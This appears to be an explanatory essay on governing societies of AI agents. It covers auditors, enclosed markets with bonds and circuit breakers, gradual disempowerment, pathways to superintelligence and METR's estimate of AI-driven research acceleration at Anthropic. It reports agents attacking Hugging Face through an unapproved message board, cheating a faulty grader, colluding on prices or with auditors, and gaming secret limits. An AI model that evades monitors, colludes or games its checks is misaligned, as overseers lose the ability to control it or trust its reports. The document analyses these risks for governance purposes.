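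Finding a bias still requires someone to think of the right test. Baronchelli reports that, in experiments by Laurito and colleagues, language models choosing between products or academic papers favoured descriptions written by language models more than human judges did. If hiring systems have the same bias, applicants who write their own CVs will be at a disadvantage. Comparing pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would not reveal this, and discrimination law does not protect people who write their own CVs as a group.

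If the company insists that dispatchers do need driving experience, someone has to settle the dispute, and Evans and colleagues don't say who. The natural choice is a human judge, since the dispute is partly about what the law means by a necessary requirement. Evans and colleagues do imagine a judicial AI that evaluates whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards, and a judge could use a similar system to check the statistics. But if that system decided the case, someone would have to audit it too. Existing constitutions avoid an endless chain of auditors by arranging the checks in a circle. The company can take the department to court, the legislature can change the law after the court has ruled, and voters can replace the legislature.

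Evans and colleagues appeal to the American founders for the principle that power must check power. The 1788 essay they cite argues that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", with officials defending their own branch of government because their standing depends on it. An AI auditor has no career to protect, so its builders must find a substitute. It will tend to report too many violations if they reward it for each one, and too few if they reward it for closing cases without complaints from companies.

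The audit can also work as intended at every company and still miss the harm. If 20 firms use hiring systems with the same blind spot, each may pass even though the same people can't get an interview at any of them. The department would have to compare rejections across firms to notice this.

Evans and colleagues describe the alternative as a securities regulator sending business graduates with Excel spreadsheets to fight collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms. A middle course would be for officials to use powerful AI to analyse the records but make the decisions about values themselves. This would be slower than a fully automatic audit, but staff would not have to build a complete account of equity or due process into software.

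### A market with four layers of protection

Three months before the Science article, five Google DeepMind researchers published a more detailed design in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent.

Tomašev and colleagues base their argument on economics rather than evolutionary transitions. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. A scaffold designed for one kind of work may make an agent worse at others, which encourages specialisation. Shared communication standards then let specialised agents find and use each other. The result would be AGI as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. This argument depends on prices, and they expect specialised models to stay slightly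 cheaper even if general ones become much less expensive. Coordination takes so much work in existing teams that a slight saving may not be enough to justify it.

A patchwork of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because a better orchestrator could connect existing agents and suddenly make them far more capable together. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore watch for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They would also look for stable, busy clusters in records of communication between agents.

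They expect no single safeguard to be sufficient, so they propose four layers:

| Layer | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Market design | Enclosed markets, identities, reputations, bonds, taxes on harm, automatic pauses |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to attack, a reliable off switch, individual containment |
| Monitoring | Live tracking, trained human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for investigating failures |
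| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international rules |

Suppose the haulage company's hiring agent wants to buy a background check from another firm's agent. Both work in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment with few connections to the outside, all of which overseers can watch. Each agent, and any agent it creates, has an identity that nobody can forge and that leads back to a legally verified owner. The seller has registered as a researcher of court records, so it can read those but not bank accounts. It deposits a bond before taking the job, and a tamper-proof log records what it does. When it delivers the report, an AI judge supplied by an independent body checks the work against the contract, and a program releases the payment.

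If an overseer later finds that the seller invented a criminal record, the seller forfeits the bond and loses its right to trade. The bond must be larger when overseers catch fewer cheats. Suppose inventing a report saves the seller $500. If overseers catch one fake in five, any bond above $2,500 makes cheating lose money on average. If they catch one in a hundred, the bond has to exceed $50,000, and many honest small firms couldn't afford to take part.

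Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, and they would tax agents for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with nearly duplicate text makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. They accept that duplicates are sometimes useful and that such harm can be hard to estimate.

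Automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, deal with mistakes that happen too fast for people to catch. Baronchelli describes how two booksellers on Amazon let algorithms price a biology text in 2011. One algorithm set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one copy cost $23,698,655.93. A rule that paused sales whenever a price doubled would have taken effect after three rounds.

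Other limits are meant to prevent runaway growth in ability. An agent that runs programs could not directly call one that reads private data, and would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway. If a group of agents suddenly did much better on tests, gathered an unusual amount of computing power or began creating new agents very quickly, the market would quarantine it and cut its resources. Overseers also need to be able to stop an agent and all the work it has handed to others. Otherwise, switching off the background-check agent might leave three subcontractors still collecting court records.

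Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a society of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to interpret hidden reasoning. This is true only if the agents use only channels that overseers can see. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had used an unapproved message board.

People are also too slow to check every decision. An overseer who spends five minutes on each one can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so a million decisions a day would need more than 10,000 overseers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge a tension between safety and usefulness, because an enclosed market is valuable only if its agents can affect the world outside, and each way of doing so is a possible escape route.

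Persuading operators to join an enclosed market may be the hardest part. Many agents already work on the open internet, and operators have little reason to move them into a market with bonds, taxes and limits on growth. Baronchelli cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that, on the present course, an economy of agents will emerge by accident and spill over into the human one. Insurers could refuse to cover agents outside the enclosed market, or governments could forbid certain transactions outside it. The regulatory layer therefore has to come early, even though Tomašev and colleagues put market design first.

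### The June 2026 research programme

Many of these measures do not yet exist in a form that anyone could use. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on them. The partners are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four aims:

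- to build realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- to learn how groups of agents gain new abilities and how networks of them fail;
- to stress-test systems for identity, reputation and binding commitments;
- to develop ways of monitoring agents in use and limiting the harm they do together.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says the funders are most interested in agents that belong to different owners. This is sensible because the agents in the Hugging Face attack and the mathematics experiment, in each case, worked for a single company, so those cases reveal little about agents whose owners have opposing interests. The funders also ask applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway.

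Grants last one or two years and can be as large as $1 million, so the full sum would fund ten projects of that size or about 33 at $300,000 each. Companies can take part in projects but not lead them, and nobody may spend the money on lobbying. The funders planned to choose the projects in autumn 2026, so the programme has no research results yet.

Two of the papers behind the call differ on how centralised the governance of agents should be. ARIA's programme aims to let agents make secure contracts without intermediaries, in order to preserve pluralism. Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory of identities and overseers who can halt the market. They admit that a company, a government or the patchwork AGI itself could capture these central institutions and use them for its own purposes. Decentralisation would reduce that risk but make the system harder to stop.

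### Who answers for a role

Neely's objection about accountability applies to institutional alignment because it relies on roles that different occupants can fill. He argues that a board or regulator can't usefully inspect a set of models and tools that keeps rearranging itself, but it can ask who designed the orchestration, what it may do and who is accountable when it goes wrong. He suggests asking a company to name the one executive responsible for the whole system, and to say who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration.

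The courtroom example supports Neely's point. The role of judge is the same from case to case, but each judge is a named person who must withdraw if a relative is on trial and whose rulings a higher court can overturn. How capable the occupant of a role is also matters. Baronchelli reports that in December 2025 Anthropic ran a marketplace in which AI agents traded belongings for 69 of its employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. The employees with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

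Tomašev and colleagues partly answer Neely. Their identity system would connect each agent to a legal owner, and they point out that corporate law already holds a firm liable without first deciding which employee was at fault. This works because a firm has assets and a registered address. When agents from five companies briefly cooperate, they share neither, so a court would still need a way to divide the damages. Compulsory insurance could at least ensure that the victim gets paid while the companies dispute their shares.

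Identifying an agent's owner helps less when no owner has done anything wrong. Baronchelli uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who makes an agreement, and the author, who authorised it. If someone tells an agent to buy a sofa for less than $800, that person is the author of the purchase. But thousands of such purchases also establish a going price and standard terms, which nobody authorised. If every seller's agent began refusing refunds, a buyer could trace each refusal to an owner without finding anyone who had decided to abolish refunds. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with no one able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among several institutions. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put things right. Naming an executive for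 each system would satisfy Neely but would not pass this test.

### Auditors with the same faults

The protection from several layers multiplies only if the layers fail independently. If each of four independent layers stops 90 per cent of harmful actions, one harmful action in 10,000 gets through. But if all four use the same language model, and 1 per cent of harmful actions exploit a blind spot in it, at least one in 100 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues write that the layers would be robust if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". They also count it as an advantage that cooperating agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other, but this similarity is a weakness when one copy has to catch another's mistakes.

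Buying the auditor's model from a different company helps only partly, because leading models from different companies make many of the same errors. Using different types of checks works better. Comparing shortlisting rates at the haulage company takes only arithmetic, so a language model's errors cannot affect it. A human inspector can review a random sample of cases. The department can also plant violations to test the auditor. If it plants 50 and the auditor reports 45 of them, it can estimate that the auditor misses about 10% of violations, at least of the kinds that people thought to plant.

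Collusion is a different problem that doesn't require a secret agreement. Suppose two sellers each make $100 a day while both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it makes $150 on the first day, but the rival then matches the cut and both make $60 a day. After three days, the seller that cut its price has earned $270 instead of the $300 it would have earned by leaving the price alone. An algorithm can learn by trial and error that undercutting earns less. Baronchelli cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language-model agents, and also found that small, harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

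An auditor and the system it audits could fall into a similar pattern. If the department rewards its auditor for closing cases quickly, and the company's system sends records faster to auditors that ask fewer questions, both benefit from a shallow audit. Overseers who searched their messages would find requests for documents but no sign of a conspiracy.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers for intervention secret, since an agent that knows the limit is 1,000 transactions a minute can make 999. This seems to conflict with the transparency and due process that Evans and colleagues want, because a company would struggle to obey a rule it hasn't seen. Tax authorities reconcile secrecy with transparency by publishing the tax rules but not whom they will inspect. A labour department could likewise publish its standard for fair hiring but conceal which applications are tests.

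### Institutions that no longer need people

All these proposals could work as intended and still leave people with less and less influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to people, even if no AI tries to seize power. These changes can also reinforce each other, as when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the law.

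The haulage company shows how an audit could miss this. Suppose it replaces 980 of its 1,000 employees with agents. The labour department's system still checks the company's hiring and correctly finds that it fills the remaining 20 posts with perfect fairness, but the check now matters to very few people.

Evans and colleagues argue that people will remain in the loop because both people and agents will fill the roles in these institutions. This is hard to guarantee if, as they also hold, it matters little who fills a role. People could also take part without having any say over what the system does, as in a network that Tomašev and colleagues consider, where agents set the objectives and buy narrow services from human experts or pay people for physical tasks.

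A better reply is that societies can reserve some roles for people on grounds other than performance. Jurors, for example, are ordinary citizens who aren't chosen for being the best available judges of evidence. A country could likewise require human voters, human judges and a right of appeal to a person. But reserved roles can lose their power. The British monarch still approves every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. A human judge who signs whatever an AI system recommends would have about as little power.

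Many states that live on oil revenue are autocratic, which is some evidence of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens. Norway still needed most of its people to work, though, so it is a much milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

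## September to December 2026: Responses and the rival account of rapid progress

Courts, audits and bonds for agents would take years to set up, so their usefulness depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. A group at Google DeepMind had studied that question three months before the essay came out and treated cooperation among agents as only one of four ways AI could advance. By November there was also evidence from inside one company that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

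### Replies to the essay

The technology news site The Decoder covered the essay, and Neely replied to it on 6 October. His reply is about accountability. He takes the argument about capability as given, so he does not test the forecast.

Much of the criticism that applies to the essay, such as McShea's doubts about human society as an organism, was made before the essay appeared. Readers can use it to judge the essay's comparisons, but not to learn what biologists, critics of AI or safety researchers think of the essay itself.

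Some biologists did discuss the essay's central idea a week before publication. On 17 and 18 September the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, held a working group called "Symbiogenesis in the Age of Machine Intelligence". Bratton and Agüera y Arcas organised it with James Evans and Google's Alice Guan, and Google paid part of the cost. Evolutionary and synthetic biologists met philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and a historian of science fiction. Their topics included artificial life, superorganisms and thinking spread across people and machines.

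Evans told the Santa Fe Institute afterwards that symbiogenesis was "a promising way of thinking" about AI. He was an organiser of the meeting, and the institute's article includes no other participant's opinion. Evans also said that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The same is true of a pacemaker, which the wearer's children don't inherit, so his remark leaves open the harder question of whether a combination of humans and AI could be inherited.

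The article gives both the captured bacterium and multicellular life as examples of symbiogenesis, although biologists would usually distinguish the two. People and machines aren't related the way a body's cells are, so the body is a poor guide to how they might cooperate.

The group plans to publish a position paper, and some members are seeking money for joint research on "centaur" systems of people and AI. The paper would be most useful if it specified the biological conditions that a partnership has to meet and the observations that would show it had failed. Researchers could give mixed teams and AI systems working alone the same work at the same cost, then repeat the comparison with each new model. If the human contribution kept shrinking, as it did in chess, the partnership would look more like a passing stage than a merger.

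### Four pathways to superintelligence

In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI might continue to improve after it reaches human level. Its 14 authors include Shane Legg, who later became the DeepMind Institute's managing editor. The paper defines "AGI" as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

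They set the threshold this high partly to avoid saying where an individual ends and a collective begins. They note that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They therefore leave aside the choice between one mind and many, which is the main subject of the essay by Bratton and colleagues.

*Scaling* means using more computing, more data and larger models. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better methods make the same computing about 3 times as effective. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing by 10 billion.

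Spending can hardly grow like this for long. Even if it stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues would expect the cost of running a given AI job to fall by three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it requires only that existing abilities become cheaper to use. It is less clear how much the additional computing would increase ability. Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy cleverer, although a large organisation of copies might be cleverer than a single copy.

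*A new paradigm* would replace some of the methods developers now use to build AI. Developers are already trying to extend current models to keep learning after training. Switching to chips that imitate nerve cells, or to training that does not start from human writing, would be a bigger change. Researchers can project a trend from the past record of scaling, but they have no such record for an invention that nobody has made yet.

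*Coordination among agents* is the pathway closest to the essay. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated company could have aims and beliefs that differ from those of its individual agents. It would also need fewer layers of management, because its chief executive could talk to every employee. Human groups gain from knowing different things as well as from working in parallel, but today's groups of agents often gain only from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far such uniform groups can achieve more than their members would separately.

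*Recursive self-improvement* is Good's loop, in which AI helps to build better AI. Genewein and colleagues describe three versions of it, each modelled on a part of human evolution. In the first, AI improves its own code and hardware, which they compare to genetic change. In the second, it produces proofs, programs and notes that later systems learn from, which resembles culture. In the third, agents divide their work so efficiently that they free resources for more agents and narrower specialities. They point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

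These pathways can speed each other up. Suppose a company's team of agents finds a training method that needs half as much computing. This is self-improvement achieved through coordination. The company can use the computing it saves to train a larger model, which is scaling, and to run more agents. If one of those agents designs a system that keeps learning after training, the company has a new paradigm, and all its later agents may learn faster. If superintelligence followed, it would be difficult to say which pathway had led to it.

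Genewein returned to the four pathways in an essay for the DeepMind Institute on 19 November, writing that the period after AGI was becoming a subject for "empirical research and governance questions" instead of philosophical speculation. His account is compatible with that of Bratton and colleagues, because a society could produce the first AGI and larger models could then contribute most to later progress.

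### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles, including shortages of data, money and energy. One that directly affects speed is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but if effective computing grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

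The comparison covers only thinking. A million artificial researchers would still have to wait for a chip factory to be ready or a chemical reaction to finish, and they may all need the same computers for their experiments. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge these delays but find it hard to believe that so many researchers would make no difference.

Another obstacle, the "abstraction barrier", would support the essay's view. Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues think that a model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier limits each model to roughly human ability, large groups might be the only way to get much further without a new paradigm.

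However, a thousand copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same concepts. They could divide up the calculations, but more discussion would not give them the observations that a telescope provides. People overcame this barrier over centuries, partly by working together and partly by measuring things. A group of agents would probably need to do both, using laboratories and instruments.

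Self-improvement also requires a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. In a revised version of their paper, Genewein and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face and the cheating in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment to show how this can fail. If a company had used that experiment's faulty grader to choose its next model, it might have chosen the model that was best at cheating. More agents make the problem worse, because they search for flaws in parallel and all of them can exploit a flaw that one finds.

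People may also slow AI down deliberately. When the DeepMind Institute opened, its directors named "loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slowing the release of the most advanced models, and Constantin reported that Legg told the Financial Times this call was "worth considering". Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will coordinate well enough to slow AI down, since each fears that its rivals will gain an advantage.

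### How long each doubling takes

Whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends on how long each gain takes compared with the one before. Suppose an AI system needs 12 months to double its own capability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The total time is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

All the doublings fit within two years, however many there are. After ten of them, the system is 1,024 times as capable as it was at the start, and about 17 hours of the two years remain. With steady growth, where every doubling takes 12 months, the system is four times as capable after two years and takes ten years to become 1,024 times as capable.

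The difference comes from how much research each doubling requires. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 units of work and the system completes one unit a month. With twice the capability, it completes two units a month. If the second doubling also takes 12 units, the system finishes it in 6 months. If it takes 24 units because the easy ideas are gone, the system again needs 12 months. If it takes 30 units, the system needs 15 months, and progress slows.

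| Capability compared with the start | Same work for each doubling | Twice the work each time | 2.5 times the work each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 18 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| 32 times | 23.3 months | 60 months | 98 months |
| 1,024 times | just under 24 months | 120 months | 399 months |

The arithmetic is the same for one mind and for thousands of agents. Suppose each doubling requires 12,000 months of work by a single agent. A thousand agents finish the first doubling in 12 months, and so does one system that works as fast as all of them together. Afterwards the company may have two thousand agents, a thousand agents each twice as productive, or a single system twice as fast. In each case the next doubling takes 6 months.

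If coordination problems mean that twice as many agents produce only 1.6 times as much, the doublings take 12, 7.5, about 4.7 months and so on, and all of them fit within 32 months instead of 24. If each doubling also requires twice as much work as the last, each takes a quarter longer than the one before, as in the table's last column. A single mind can have delays too, for instance if it has to see the result of one experiment before planning the next. The number of minds therefore affects the pace only through how much work they get done.

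No physical system can keep doubling forever. Genewein and colleagues expect limits to make growth follow an S-curve, but they don't know how far above human ability it would flatten. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such limits in a mathematical model, in which superintelligence arrives 72 years after AGI if there is no self-improvement. Weak feedback shortens the gap to about 53 years, and very strong feedback to less than half a year. These figures depend on illustrative thresholds and settings, so they are not forecasts, but they show that progress can be extremely fast for a while even if it must eventually slow down.

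### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

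METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

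METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Taken literally, this means that AI supplied 0.8 of the rise in pace from 1 to about 2, and that the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. METR's staff estimated the 80 per cent by judgment, because nobody could run the same company for a year without AI for comparison. They also thought other causes had contributed more in late 2025.

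The tests in the index mostly have clear right answers. Researchers also have to choose worthwhile problems and notice when results are misleading, and the index may miss slower progress in those skills. The amount of code written is even less informative. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Even if the new code was as useful as the old, research also depends on other work. In a simple economic model that gives coding and all other work equal weight, eight times as much code with no change in the other work yields only about 2.8 times as much research.

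Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the removed details could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of its report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. That number can be described as "less than 2" or "about 2", but the two phrases leave readers with quite different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated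 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

One year at twice the old pace doesn't show which column of the timing table applies. It will take more measurements to tell a single jump from the beginning of an explosion. The next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace if the current pace holds, and four if it doubles again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period.

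### Thousands of copies in one company

Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of its best model to help develop the next one. Some write code, some run experiments and others check results. A few hundred people decide what to try, and a scaffold assigns the work. The copies and the people form an organisation rather than a lone machine rewriting itself, so Bratton and colleagues could fairly call it a society that produces intelligence.

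But the product of all this work is a better model. The index behind METR's main estimate measures Anthropic's models, not the organisation that builds them. When the next model is ready, the company can replace all ten thousand copies with it in a day, and most of the improvement is in a single trained network. Someone who expects one very capable system could reasonably see the society of people and agents as the means of building it.

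The example therefore supports the essay's account of how AI research might accelerate and its opponents' account of what that research produces. It gives neither side evidence about whether separate agents are necessary. To find out, the company could give one agent the same budget as the group and have it work through the company's research problems in sequence. If that agent made the same discoveries more slowly, the copies would have contributed speed. If it missed discoveries that the group had made because its members pursued different ideas or caught each other's errors, there would be a stronger case that the group was more than a fast way to run one model.

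Genewein and colleagues picture two kinds of future AI society. One is a huge collective of nearly identical agents that share everything they learn, which they compare to the Borg in *Star Trek*. The other is a changing mixture of very different specialists that interact through something like a market. The ten thousand copies are much closer to the first kind. They have one owner, one budget and the same training, so they offer little of the disagreement and mutual checking that Evans and colleagues hoped for.

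Ownership also affects who could stop such a group. A company that runs all the copies can pause them with one decision, which the owners of ten thousand independent agents could not easily do. The company can also direct all the copies towards one goal. Bostrom's fear that a project with a short lead might dominate the world therefore applies to that company even if no single copy is cleverer than a person.
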